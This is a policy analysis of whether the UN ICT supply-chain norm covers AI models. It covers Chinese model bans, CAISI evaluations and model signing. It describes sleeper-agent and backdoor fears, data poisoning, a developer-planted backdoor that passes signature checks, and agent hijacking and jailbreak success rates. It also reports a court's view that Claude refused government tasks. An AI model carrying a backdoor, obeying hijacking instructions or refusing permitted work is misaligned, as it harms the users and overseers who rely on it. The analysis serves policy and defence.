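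In Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears*, experts disagreed about the study. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London thought the evidence too thin for claims about Chinese models as a class. The independent researcher Lennart Heim found the study credible but thought deliberate triggers "pretty implausible" and suspected the results were a side effect of political fine-tuning. He added that a coding agent may read an agency's name in the licence notice at the top of a file, so a programmer could set off such an effect without mentioning the agency.

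### Content as a security threat

Russia and China have long argued that information itself can threaten a state's security. In a 2009 agreement with four Central Asian neighbours, they listed threats that included the spread of information harmful to another country's political system or its "spiritual, moral and cultural environment". Western governments prefer the terms ICT security or cybersecurity, meaning the protection of systems and data. The United Kingdom told the UN in 2013 that it did not accept "information security" in the broader sense, because governments could use the term to justify more limits on free expression.

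The dispute extended to supply chains while the experts were still negotiating norm (i). In January 2015, China, Russia and four other states sent the UN a draft code of conduct for information security. One clause asked states to secure ICT supply chains to prevent other countries from exploiting their dominance in technology to threaten a state's "political, economic and social security". The experts did not adopt this wording, and in 2021 their successors only noted the proposal. Kastelic records that Russia has since put forward a concept for a binding convention on information security, with Belarus, Cuba and North Korea among the co-sponsors.

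Suppose a Western government told the Global Mechanism that Qwen's answers about Xinjiang were a harmful hidden function because they misled its officials. China could respond that an American model's answers were also trained deliberately, that nobody told Chinese users how, and that they threaten political stability. The Western government would have to reply that its own account of Xinjiang was true and China's was false. It may well be right, but it would then be arguing that false political content is a security threat, which is very close to the position it has opposed since 2009.

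Some Americans already combine concerns about influence and spying. Uren quotes Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, who said CrowdStrike's research showed that the Chinese Communist Party would "spew harmful disinformation" as well as collect Americans' data, though the research was about neither. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote of the "combined threats of adversarial influence and cyber espionage" from Chinese open models.

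A more careful government could object to the seller's failure to disclose that a state's political rules had shaped the product, rather than to the content itself. That objection doesn't depend on whose account is true, and it would apply equally to an American developer that changed its public model to satisfy a federal order. A developer could meet this standard with a few sentences in the model's documentation, although a Chinese company might find it risky to write that its model gives the official version of 1989.

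This reply addresses concealment but does not settle whether the harm condition is met. If the harm the government alleges is that readers came away with the wrong view of Xinjiang, its complaint is again about content. The reply is fully adequate only when the harm is technical, such as a paragraph missing from a translation or a website that lets anyone read its members' data. In other cases, a government could still ask vendors for disclosure as good practice, which the 2021 guidance encourages, without accusing anyone of planting a hidden function.

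### Does norm (e) fit better?

Norm (e) asks states to respect human rights, including freedom of expression, "in ensuring the secure use of ICTs". The 2021 guidance mentions the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information regardless of frontiers". Unlike norm (i), this norm doesn't require concealment or damage to a system, so an open refusal to discuss Tiananmen can fall under it as easily as a slanted answer. The norm applies to how states secure ICTs, and China sets its limits on political answers in a cybersecurity standard, so a government can point out that calling censorship a security measure doesn't exempt it from norm (e).

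States have not agreed on this reading. Kastelic reports that a few delegations in the OEWG described the blocking of political content, along with mass surveillance and internet shutdowns, as contrary to norm (e). The point didn't win consensus and is missing from the final report. The guidance also refers to states' "respective obligations", and China has signed but never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on free expression. Even that treaty allows some restrictions, for instance to protect national security, if they are necessary and set out in law.

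The norm protects people in China better than it protects the foreign ministry. A Chinese user may have no lawful alternative to a censored chatbot, and the state that should respect that user's rights is the same one that wrote the censorship rules. The ministry chose its model and can still consult other models, newspapers and its own diplomats. The ministry would have a much stronger complaint if a government ordered a slant only in the export version. States could then treat the model as part of a covert information campaign.

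## Does excluding foreign-made AI carry out the norm or break it?

A government that distrusts a foreign AI model can stop using it. Since January 2025, governments in Europe, Asia, Australia and North America have restricted Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's. In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded the models of Anthropic, an American company. Each of these governments could call its decision a reasonable step to protect the supply chain, but a ban can also shield a country's own companies from competition, which the 2021 guidance was written partly to discourage.

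### Objectivity and equal footing

Paragraph 57 of the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) bears on bans because it says that risk frameworks should be "objective and impartial" and that all states should be able to "compete and innovate on an equal footing". The second phrase is weaker than it looks, because the experts suggested only "increased attention" to equal footing and also wanted states to safeguard national security. A government that considers equal footing and still bans a product has done roughly what the experts suggested.

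Objectivity is a more useful standard, because outsiders can check whether a government published its criteria, applied them to every supplier and limited the ban to what its stated reasons cover. The guidance doesn't require a government to find a hidden function before it acts, and a government that waited for proof might wait indefinitely.

The two phrases conflict when the risk comes from the maker's country. Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and a ministry may reasonably refuse to depend on any supplier that a foreign government can secretly compel. That criterion is objective in form because it doesn't single out a country, but no Chinese company can meet it by making a better product.

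The experts also wanted risk frameworks to be consistent with a state's international obligations, including those on trade. Trade obligations leave a government fairly free to choose whom it buys from. China, for example, has not joined the World Trade Organization's agreement on government purchasing, so the United States has not promised under it to let Chinese companies bid for federal contracts. A ban on selling a product to anyone in the country would need a better justification than a limit on what the government itself buys.

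Governments had the same argument over Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. In August 2018, Australia in effect barred Huawei from its 5G networks. The guidance named no company but referred to suppliers that a foreign government could direct in ways that conflict with Australian law. China complained at the World Trade Organization that the restriction was discriminatory.

The United Kingdom had taken a more technical approach. From 2010, a Huawei-funded centre supervised by British officials examined the company's products and source code. In 2019 its oversight board reported serious defects in Huawei's software engineering, but the UK's cyber security centre did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. A decade of inspection produced no public evidence of a planted function. The government still banned Huawei from 5G in 2020. Its stated reason was that new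 American sanctions would force Huawei to change its chip suppliers, making its equipment harder to vet.

In *Supply Chain Security in the Cyber Age*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Demidov and Persi Paoli found that states had no standard process for dealing with foreign technology vendors. More and more states were therefore writing national rules, which raised vendors' costs and made international efforts less coherent. The report recommended harmonising these rules and making them more transparent. Governments had not done so by the time DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in January 2025.

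### The restrictions on DeepSeek

Governments reacted within days. These are some of the main restrictions:

| Date | Government | What it restricted | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Italy | The chatbot's use of Italians' data | Inadequate answers about data protection |
| January–February 2025 | Taiwan | Use by public bodies | Data leaking to China; censorship |
| January–February 2025 | Texas and New York | Use on state government devices | Data collection; in New York also censorship |
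| February 2025 | Australia | Use on government systems and devices | Data collection; a foreign government's legal power |
| February 2025 | South Korea | Use on government computers; new downloads, for about two months | Data collection and leaks |
| July 2025 | Czechia | Use in public administration | Data sent to China; Chinese law |
| October 2026 | United States | Purchase and use by civilian agencies | Data held in China; Chinese law; sensitive prompts |

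Almost all of these decisions are based on where the data go and who could demand them, with censorship as a supporting reason. None of the governments announced finding a backdoor in DeepSeek's weights.

South Korea came closest to finding a hidden function. Its privacy regulator suspended downloads of DeepSeek, then concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a company owned by ByteDance without their consent. This resembles the coding application that secretly sends a ministry's requests abroad. But the regulator did not show that the Chinese government had ordered the transfer, and DeepSeek said it had stopped sending the prompts.

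*DeepSeek*, a briefing by the American nonprofit Center for Internet Security, makes the stronger allegation that DeepSeek's code contains "what appears to be an intentionally hidden backdoor" with links to servers and companies that the Chinese government controls. This seems to be the finding of the Canadian security company Feroot, which in February 2025 reported disguised code on DeepSeek's login page that could send information to the state-owned operator China Mobile. The researchers who examined the page saw no data go to China Mobile when they logged in from North America. "Backdoor" is therefore a strong word for it, though the code was a good reason to keep officials off the website.

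Both findings concern the service that DeepSeek hosts, not the model's weights. A ministry that runs the weights on its own machines avoids sending data to China, but it still gets whatever DeepSeek trained into the model. The warning from Czechia's cyber security agency exempted open DeepSeek models that users run locally without contact with the company's servers, provided the source code is available for review. In 2025, Microsoft similarly barred its employees from using DeepSeek's app while offering the R1 model on its own cloud.

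The American order of 2026 doesn't make this distinction. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin wrote that DeepSeek's models presented "multiple threat vectors", according to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026). He mentioned servers in China, Chinese security laws, the collection of personal information, and prompts that might pass sensitive data to the Chinese government. CyberScoop noted that some of these concerns would apply to American models too.

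Yet the order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). That appears to include an American company's product that runs DeepSeek's weights on servers in Virginia, where no prompt would reach China. Fear of a backdoor trained into the model could still justify banning such a product, but the published reasons are mostly about data, so the ban covers more than they justify.

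Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain*, a law firm's guide to the 2018 act behind the DeepSeek order, explains that a council of several agencies assesses the risk and makes a recommendation. The homeland security department, the Pentagon or the director of national intelligence can then issue an order for its own group of agencies. Agencies that want an exception to the DeepSeek order must apply 60 days ahead with a "compelling justification".

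This is the kind of regular framework the 2021 experts had in mind, but it has not always been transparent. The first public order under the act, in September 2025, excluded the software company Acronis and gave no reason, according to LexBlog. Mullin gave reasons for excluding DeepSeek, but the public could not read them for about three months. CyberScoop dates the order to 26 June and Bot Mutiny to 24 July, and the government published it on 20 October.

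The order doesn't bind private companies or individuals, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). But experts quoted in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) said that software firms and cloud providers might avoid Chinese models too. A company that sells to both the government and the public has reason to build one product without DeepSeek instead of two versions. Separately, the defence act that President Trump signed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

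### The American evaluations of Chinese models

A government can make a ban more objective by testing the product. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this testing. In September 2025, it published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies.

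DeepSeek did poorly in the security tests. CAISI ran the models as agents and placed malicious instructions in material they had to read, a technique called agent hijacking. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When CAISI used a common method for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

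CAISI also measured how often the models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives. The rates were 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek, and 2–3% for the American models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

These are reasons to be careful with DeepSeek, but CAISI did not list a backdoor among its findings. An agent that obeys instructions in a stranger's email has a weakness that anybody can exploit, including criminals who attack Chinese users. That weakness falls under norm (j), on vulnerabilities, unless somebody left it there on purpose.

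The evaluation's mandate and presentation raised doubts about its impartiality. In his AI plan, the president had directed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and the possible foreign influence of "adversary" systems. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The marketing firm Winsome Marketing argued on its blog that the mandate had presupposed the conclusion, but accepted that the security weaknesses appeared genuine.

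Other criticism concerned what CAISI compared. It found that one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. An article on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC objected that CAISI had left out DeepSeek's newest models, which had come out in the weeks before and cost less than half as much to use. It also criticized the report for not mentioning that people can run DeepSeek's models on their own machines.

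CAISI's later work looks more balanced. It reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored lower than GPT-5 on software engineering (56.2% to 63.0%) but higher on one mathematics test (93.1% to 91.8%). Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese government talking points when it was asked in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had enlarged the set of questions, so these rates can't be compared with DeepSeek's earlier ones. CAISI later estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, but found it more cost-efficient than its American rival on five of seven benchmarks.

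CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on this Chinese model, though it withstood CAISI's own automated attacks less well than the closed American models did. So Chinese models don't all share the weakness CAISI had found in DeepSeek. Instead of banning Chinese models, a government worried about hijacking could set a maximum rate of successful attacks for every supplier, a limit that GLM-5.2 might meet even though DeepSeek's R1 would not.

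The method still makes some comparisons uneven. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own servers, but it tested the security of the closed American models with their makers' extra filters switched on. The results fairly reflect what a buyer gets in each case but are less fair as a comparison of the models themselves. CAISI acknowledged that tests of the Chinese companies' own services might produce different results.

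The GLM-5.2 report has no section that tests for a backdoor either. CAISI has since evaluated another model, Kimi K3, jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A second government's involvement makes the results harder to dismiss as American propaganda, although Beijing may not regard the UK, a close American ally, as neutral.

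The measurements seem honest, but the choice of whom to investigate does not seem impartial. A government can use such results in an objective procedure if it holds suppliers from every country to the same limits. The American order against DeepSeek names no other company, and its published reasons are mainly about data and Chinese law.

### China's reply and its own restrictions

China responded to the American order on the day it was published. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*). The commerce ministry called the measures discriminatory and said they disrupted "a fair competitive market environment", according to *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times. That phrase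 is close to the language of equal footing that Chinese and American experts both accepted in 2021.

China is in a weak position to make this complaint because its own market is less open. A foreign chatbot for the Chinese public would have to meet the same political standards as a domestic one, and the Interim Measures allow the authorities to block foreign services that break the rules. Apple turned to Alibaba for AI features on iPhones in China. The separation is also partly the American companies' choice, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there.

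China has also excluded foreign hardware, and not only Nvidia's chips. In May 2023 its internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron. The regulator said a review had found serious security problems but didn't publish them, so Micron could not show that it had fixed them. The decision was no more transparent than the American order against Acronis.

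China's own conduct doesn't refute its argument, however, because whether the DeepSeek order is too broad doesn't depend on how China treats Micron. An open Chinese market wouldn't make the complaint much stronger either, because when a ministry decides not to use a model, the company can still sell it to everyone else.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's case raises only the question of control, because foreign ownership is not at issue. The company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The terms prohibited the use of Anthropic's Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

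Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused two days later. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and the department then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

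Anthropic challenged the exclusion, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). According to the majority, the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation under way overseas. The court held that the department's resulting doubt about whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended" was a risk the law covers.

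Much depends on how the 2018 act defines supply chain risk. Besides the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, the definition covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation to disrupt its use, and it doesn't repeat the word "maliciously" before that phrase. One could still read the whole list, which starts with sabotage, as covering only hostile acts, and a company that openly enforces its contract is not obviously a saboteur. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a comment by a technology industry association, calls the decision troubling because it widens what counts as a risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

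In August a federal judge in San Francisco had reached a different result on a parallel designation, which the Pentagon had made under another law. The judge found that designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals court rejected a similar claim because, in its view, the department had acted on the company's refusal of a contract term, not its support for regulating AI. Both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations, but the courts disagree about whether the government was managing a risk or punishing a critic. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case.

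Anthropic had protections that DeepSeek's customers may not have had. The act required the Pentagon to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, notify the company and let it respond. It also gave the company 60 days to go to court. Such independent review is probably the best evidence that a framework is objective, even when the supplier loses.

Under the five-part test, Claude's restrictions are not a harmful hidden function. Anthropic had described them, and the Pentagon had signed a contract that contained the two restrictions it objected to. A customer may have excellent reasons to refuse a product with such restrictions, especially if soldiers depend on it. In that case the product doesn't suit the customer, and a government can buy another one. Calling that mismatch a supply chain risk puts it in the same category as sabotage.

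### If a maker's influence is enough

Every AI supplier can influence its model, at least while training it. If that ability alone justified exclusion, a government could exclude any supplier. It couldn't apply this criterion impartially, because every supplier would fail it and officials would need some other, unstated reason for choosing which ones to ban.

The appeals court did not go quite that far. It relied on Anthropic's power over the model, but also on tasks Claude had actually refused and a dispute about a military operation. That suggests a rule under which a government may exclude a supplier that can interfere with its work and has given it specific grounds to expect interference. Outsiders can check such grounds, but nearly every commercial model refuses some requests, so much would depend on how important the refused tasks were.

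Other countries can use the broader argument against the United States. A foreign ministry that rents an American model depends on a company that can alter it and on a government with legal power over that company. The ministry has also seen that government try to force Anthropic to drop its restrictions. But Anthropic refused, sued and won in one of two courts. A Chinese developer that defied Beijing over a matter of national security would have far less chance of winning in court. That is a reasonable basis for treating the two countries' suppliers differently, but it concerns courts and law, and a government that relies on it should say so.

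The argument also implies that a downloaded copy of an open-weight DeepSeek model is safer from its developer's continuing control than an American model hosted by its maker. But the ministry can't fully check either model for behaviour planted during training, so it has to judge which developer, and which government behind it, is more likely to have planted something.

Large countries can respond by using their own developers' models, but most countries have no developer that could replace the American and Chinese ones. If every government rejected models because a foreign maker could influence them, officials in those countries would have to do without the best models, and the few countries that make them would sell them mainly at home. That would be hard to reconcile with equal footing, even if each government applied its rule objectively.

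## What steps would apply the norm to AI?

Excluding one supplier does nothing to secure the models and chips that a government keeps using. Engineers and regulators already have several measures for securing them that fit the 2021 guidance, and most governments could adopt these without a new UN agreement. Each measure addresses only some kinds of tampering, and none reliably detects a backdoor that the developer itself trained into a model.

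### Signing model files

A signed model works much like a signed software update. The developer calculates a checksum for every file, lists the checksums and signs the list with a secret key. The user then needs only the developer's public key to check that release and every later one. Without a signature, the user would have to get each new checksum through a channel the attacker doesn't control.

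The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released the first full version of a tool for signing models in April 2025, and Nvidia signs the models in its own catalogue. The tool can use Sigstore, a free service that ties each signature to an account and records it in a public log. The log would help if a government secretly ordered a hub to send one ministry a doctored file. If the ministry accepted only logged signatures from the developer, the attacker would have to sign the file in the developer's name, which would add a log entry that the developer could notice. But signing is voluntary on the main hubs, so users can't count on finding a signature.

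Now suppose the developer is the attacker. It trains a coding model to write insecure code for one ministry, which gives it a backdoored file, $\tilde W$. It calculates the checksum $H(\tilde W)$, signs it and publishes both. The ministry downloads a file, $W'$, and its software tests whether

$$H(W') = H(\tilde W)$$

The two are equal and the signature verifies, so the software reports that the model is authentic. This is correct, because the developer did publish this file and nobody has changed it since. But the model will still write insecure code whenever a request names the ministry.

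Signing works much better against a republisher. If a hobbyist adds a backdoor to a signed model and passes the copy off as the original, the copy fails the signature check. The hobbyist could sign the copy under another name, but the ministry could then see that the name isn't the developer's. Signing gives little protection if an intruder controls the developer's release system, as in the second of the two attacks on LiteLLM, because that system would sign the malware too.

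A signature can also help after someone finds a backdoor. The developer can't easily deny publishing the file, unless it can show that someone stole its key or broke into its systems. Investigators then know whose training records to ask for.

### Ingredient lists and training data records

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into an AI system. It usually names the model and its version, the model it was built from, the datasets, and the software libraries with their versions. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for software lists, added sections for AI in 2023 and 2024, respectively. In 2025, cyber security agencies from the G7 countries published a shared outline of what an AI bill of materials should contain.

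The lists are most useful once someone has found a problem. When PyPI blocked the malicious versions of LiteLLM, an organisation with complete lists could have searched them and known within minutes whether it was affected. A list can also show that a renamed model is really a version of Qwen, which a buyer may want to know for political as well as technical reasons. But the developer writes the list, so it won't include a backdoor that the developer wants to hide or one that arrived in poisoned data without the developer's knowledge.

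Records of training data could help counter data poisoning. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, although models released before then have until August 2027. In the official template, developers name large datasets and list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of text collected. California has required a less detailed description since January 2026.

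Neither law would expose 250 poisoned documents on a few obscure websites, because lawmakers wrote these rules mainly to address copyright and transparency. An investigator would need a fuller, private record of every document's address, date and checksum. Keeping one is feasible, since a common kind of checksum takes up 32 bytes, and a billion of them would fill 32 gigabytes, less than a quarter of the space needed for a model with 70 billion weights. If somebody later discovered a trigger, the developer could search its archive for documents containing it, and the checksums would show whether anyone had altered the archive since training.

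### Certification and security-by-design law

The 2021 experts suggested independent certification in paragraph 58 of their report, and many countries already certify ordinary ICT products. The G7 governments list labelling, evaluation and certification schemes among the steps they have taken under norm (i), along with stricter public procurement and export controls on malicious tools.

AI certificates so far mostly cover the company rather than its models. Several large developers, including Anthropic, are certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. An auditor checks that the company has procedures for assessing risks and follows them. If those procedures restrict access to training runs, they could make an insider's backdoor less likely. But certification doesn't show that a particular model is free of backdoors, and no widely recognised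 scheme certifies that a language model has no hidden functions. Backdoor detection is too limited for a certifier to guarantee this.

A more modest certificate would still be useful. The certifier could inspect the training records, check who had access, run the available scanners and tie the result to the checksum of one file. Anyone who fine-tuned the model would need a new certificate. Finding a certifier that buyers in rival countries would trust would be harder, since a Chinese laboratory's approval would reassure few people in Washington, and vice versa.

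The most ambitious security-by-design law is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers must design products to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, supply security updates, and keep a bill of materials for their software. They may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and give a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Fines for the most serious violations can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

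A company that sold a product after planting a backdoor in it would seem to break this law, because it would know the product had an exploitable vulnerability. The law gives an employee a reason to report the backdoor and a regulator the power to act, though it doesn't make the backdoor easier to find.

How far the act covers a bare file of weights is less clear, because it defines software as the part of an information system that consists of "computer code", and weights are numbers that code uses. The act also exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. However, a company that builds a free component into a product it sells must check that the component doesn't compromise the product's security. For example, a Dutch firm that sells the tax office a chatbot based on a hobbyist's fine-tuned model must check the model. This duty partly fills the gap that the 2021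 guidance leaves for models that people give away.

Other countries have started to follow. Albania told the UN in July 2026 that it was bringing its law into line with the act. Canada passed a law in June that requires certain operators in finance, telecommunications and energy to manage supply chain risks. It puts the duty on the organisation that uses a product, so it could apply to an AI model wherever the model came from.

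### Government guidance and the UN checklist

Guidance is the easiest measure to adopt, and governments have produced a good deal of it. The joint guide that agencies in eight countries wrote for organisations covers the whole AI supply chain, from data to chips. The United Kingdom published a code of practice for AI security in January 2025, which the European standards body ETSI has since turned into a standard. Under the code, developers should document where public training data came from and release checksums for the parts of a model they share. The code is voluntary, but a ministry can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

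The UN has its own guidance in the voluntary checklist of practical actions in Annex A of the 2024 progress report (A/79/214). Most of the checklist's eight actions under norm (i) repeat the 2021 guidance, including those on national risk frameworks, good practice by vendors and security by design.

Every measure described above would fit on this list. A government could count a requirement to sign models as good practice by vendors, and the Cyber Resilience Act as security by design. But a government could also satisfy every item with its rules for routers, without having done anything about AI.

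The checklist is still a draft. Kastelic records that Cuba and Iran opposed it in the OEWG, while Egypt, Russia and the United States had reservations. States only "took note" of it and agreed to keep updating it in the Global Mechanism until they could finalise it.

### What states said in July 2026

When the Global Mechanism debated the norms on 21 July, no delegation argued that norm (i) covers AI models, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a machine-made transcript. Most wanted to put the existing norms into practice, and many saw the checklist as the way to do it. The EU and South Korea called it a "living document", South Africa wanted to finalise it, and the Netherlands hoped to base voluntary self-reporting on it. Israel would accept it only after careful revision. Kiribati pointed out that a checklist sets out what a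 small state should do, but not how to do it or pay for it.

Switzerland came closest to addressing the subject. It wanted discussions to cover the risks to critical infrastructure from supply chain vulnerabilities, data poisoning and the manipulation of AI systems. It preferred to use the existing norms before writing new ones. It mentioned a Swiss-backed manual that covers supply chain security, but did not connect data poisoning to norm (i).

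China asked for new norms and listed AI first. It wanted states to "establish a barrier for the frontier AI models" against security and geopolitical risks. "Barrier" may be a poor translation of "guardrails", and China gave no draft text. On supply chains, it called for common rules and standards that work across borders, as the 2021 experts had. It also said states should oppose "man-made fragmentation of supply chains driven by political motives", presumably a reference to American restrictions on Chinese technology.

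Morocco also argued that the list of norms should not be "set in stone", because of new technologies such as AI. The transcript attributes this speech to Bangladesh, but the order of speakers shows that Morocco gave it. Bangladesh, which had proposed a norm on AI in the OEWG, did not speak in the norms debate, so the speech was not a renewal of its proposal. South Africa, which had proposed the other AI norm, did speak, but asked for a discussion of norms (f), (g) and (h), on critical infrastructure.

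Some of the strongest complaints about supply chains came in the debate on threats. Russia objected to backdoors that developers build into software and hardware for intelligence agencies "without notifying end users", according to the UN transcript of that morning's meeting. It cited the Lebanon pagers as an example of such tools causing physical damage. Iran accused the United States and Israel of exploiting commercial products and supply chains in attacks on its infrastructure, and named Cisco and HP among the suppliers.

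Russia described something very close to a harmful hidden function but did not cite norm (i), perhaps for the same reason that the United States did not cite it after SolarWinds. Russia mainly demanded binding law, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by NAMIB, a Russian association for information security.

New Zealand wanted the forum to discuss AI only as it affects cyber security, because other UN bodies already deal with AI governance. A supply chain rule for models would probably fall within that limit, since it concerns the security of a product and not its wider effects on society. UN researcher Lopez Conte (2026) examines what talks on military AI could learn from ICT security in *From Cyberspace to AI*.

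Two thematic groups will now take up the detailed work, and are due to meet for the first time in December 2026. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), a summary the institute prepared with AI tools and then reviewed, lists their topics. Australia and Egypt lead the first group, which will discuss emerging threats and technological change affecting critical infrastructure. Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the second, which will discuss building the capacity to protect that infrastructure.

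AI fits the first group's topic well, but supply chains may get little time because South Africa, Malawi, Malaysia and Switzerland asked for a focus on the norms that protect critical infrastructure. A state that wants to discuss norm (i) could still do so by using an example that involves critical infrastructure, such as a hospital or power company that runs a backdoored model.

### Guidance, a pledge or a new norm

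States that want to apply the norm to AI could agree on guidance, promise not to tamper with models, or negotiate a new norm.

**Agreed guidance** could be a sentence or two in the checklist, for instance stating that ICT products include AI models, whether sold or free, and the chips that run them. No government proposed this in July. Such an addition would suit the large group that wants to implement existing norms first, including the EU, Japan and the Pacific island states, and it fits China's request for more specific supply chain rules. Iran is a likely obstacle because it wants talks on the checklist only alongside talks on new norms.

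The main objection is that naming a technology could make the norms outdated or narrow them. Brazil argued in July that the norms had lasted because they focus on actions rather than on specific technologies. But the norm itself would not change, and an example in the guidance need not exclude anything else. The 2021 experts used the phrase "including backdoors" as an example in the same way.

A more serious risk is that a government would use the new sentence to call unwelcome political answers a hidden function. States could prevent this by repeating that the function must be able to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems. Such guidance would settle whether a model is a product, but not whether governments may plant backdoors themselves.

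**A pledge not to tamper with widely used models** would address that question directly. Governments would promise not to put hidden functions into publicly downloadable models, or into the data and chips behind them, and not to order companies to do so. The pledge would extend older proposals to ban systemic tampering so that they cover AI. Technology companies support the general idea, and Iran's text in the OEWG had some of the same content, but no leading AI power has offered such a pledge.

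Critics can fairly object that nobody could verify a promise not to plant backdoors. The nearest precedent is the United States' promise in April 2022 not to carry out destructive tests of missiles against satellites. Dozens of countries made the same promise, and that December 155 states voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for it. But a good backdoor leaves no obvious sign, so it would be harder to detect than such a test, which leaves debris that other countries can track.

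Supporters could reply that open weights make the promise riskier to break than it would be with most products. Anyone can keep a copy of the weights, and researchers can keep testing them for years as tools improve. If a researcher finds a working trigger, anyone with a copy can confirm it, although proving which government was responsible would still be hard. The promise would also give officials a reason to refuse an operation that endangers their own country's users. A promise is a weaker safeguard than verification, but it takes little effort, and a few governments could begin without waiting for consensus.

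**A new norm** has both the most open support and the most open opposition at the UN. Neither of the two existing proposals on AI is ready to use. South Africa's would "protect against AI-powered cyber operations and attacks on AI systems". It could fill the gap left by the narrow reading, since a state that backdoored a foreign model would probably be attacking an AI system, but it doesn't specify who must do what. Bangladesh's text on transparent, accountable and unbiased AI could draw the UN into the argument over AI models' political answers.

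Bangladesh also suggested that states avoid "monocultures" in ICT products, according to Kastelic's list. This idea has had less attention, but it suits AI well because if most of a country's software depends on one family of models, a single backdoor could affect all of it.

China, Iran and Morocco want new norms, and Thailand and Colombia are open to them. The United States told the meeting that the forum would not succeed by "searching for gaps that do not exist", and Israel, South Korea and Switzerland wanted states to implement the existing norms first. Their argument is reasonable, since a government that ignores the eleven existing norms may well ignore a new one. A separate norm for AI could also suggest that norm (i) had never covered AI.

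Brazil replied that states can work on old and new norms together if there is consensus, and the forum's mandate allows both. A new text could also state that it leaves norm (i) unchanged. But a single government can block a new norm because adoption requires consensus, and several have already said they see no need for one. Guidance also requires consensus but has fewer declared opponents, so it is more likely to be ready for the next plenary in 2027.
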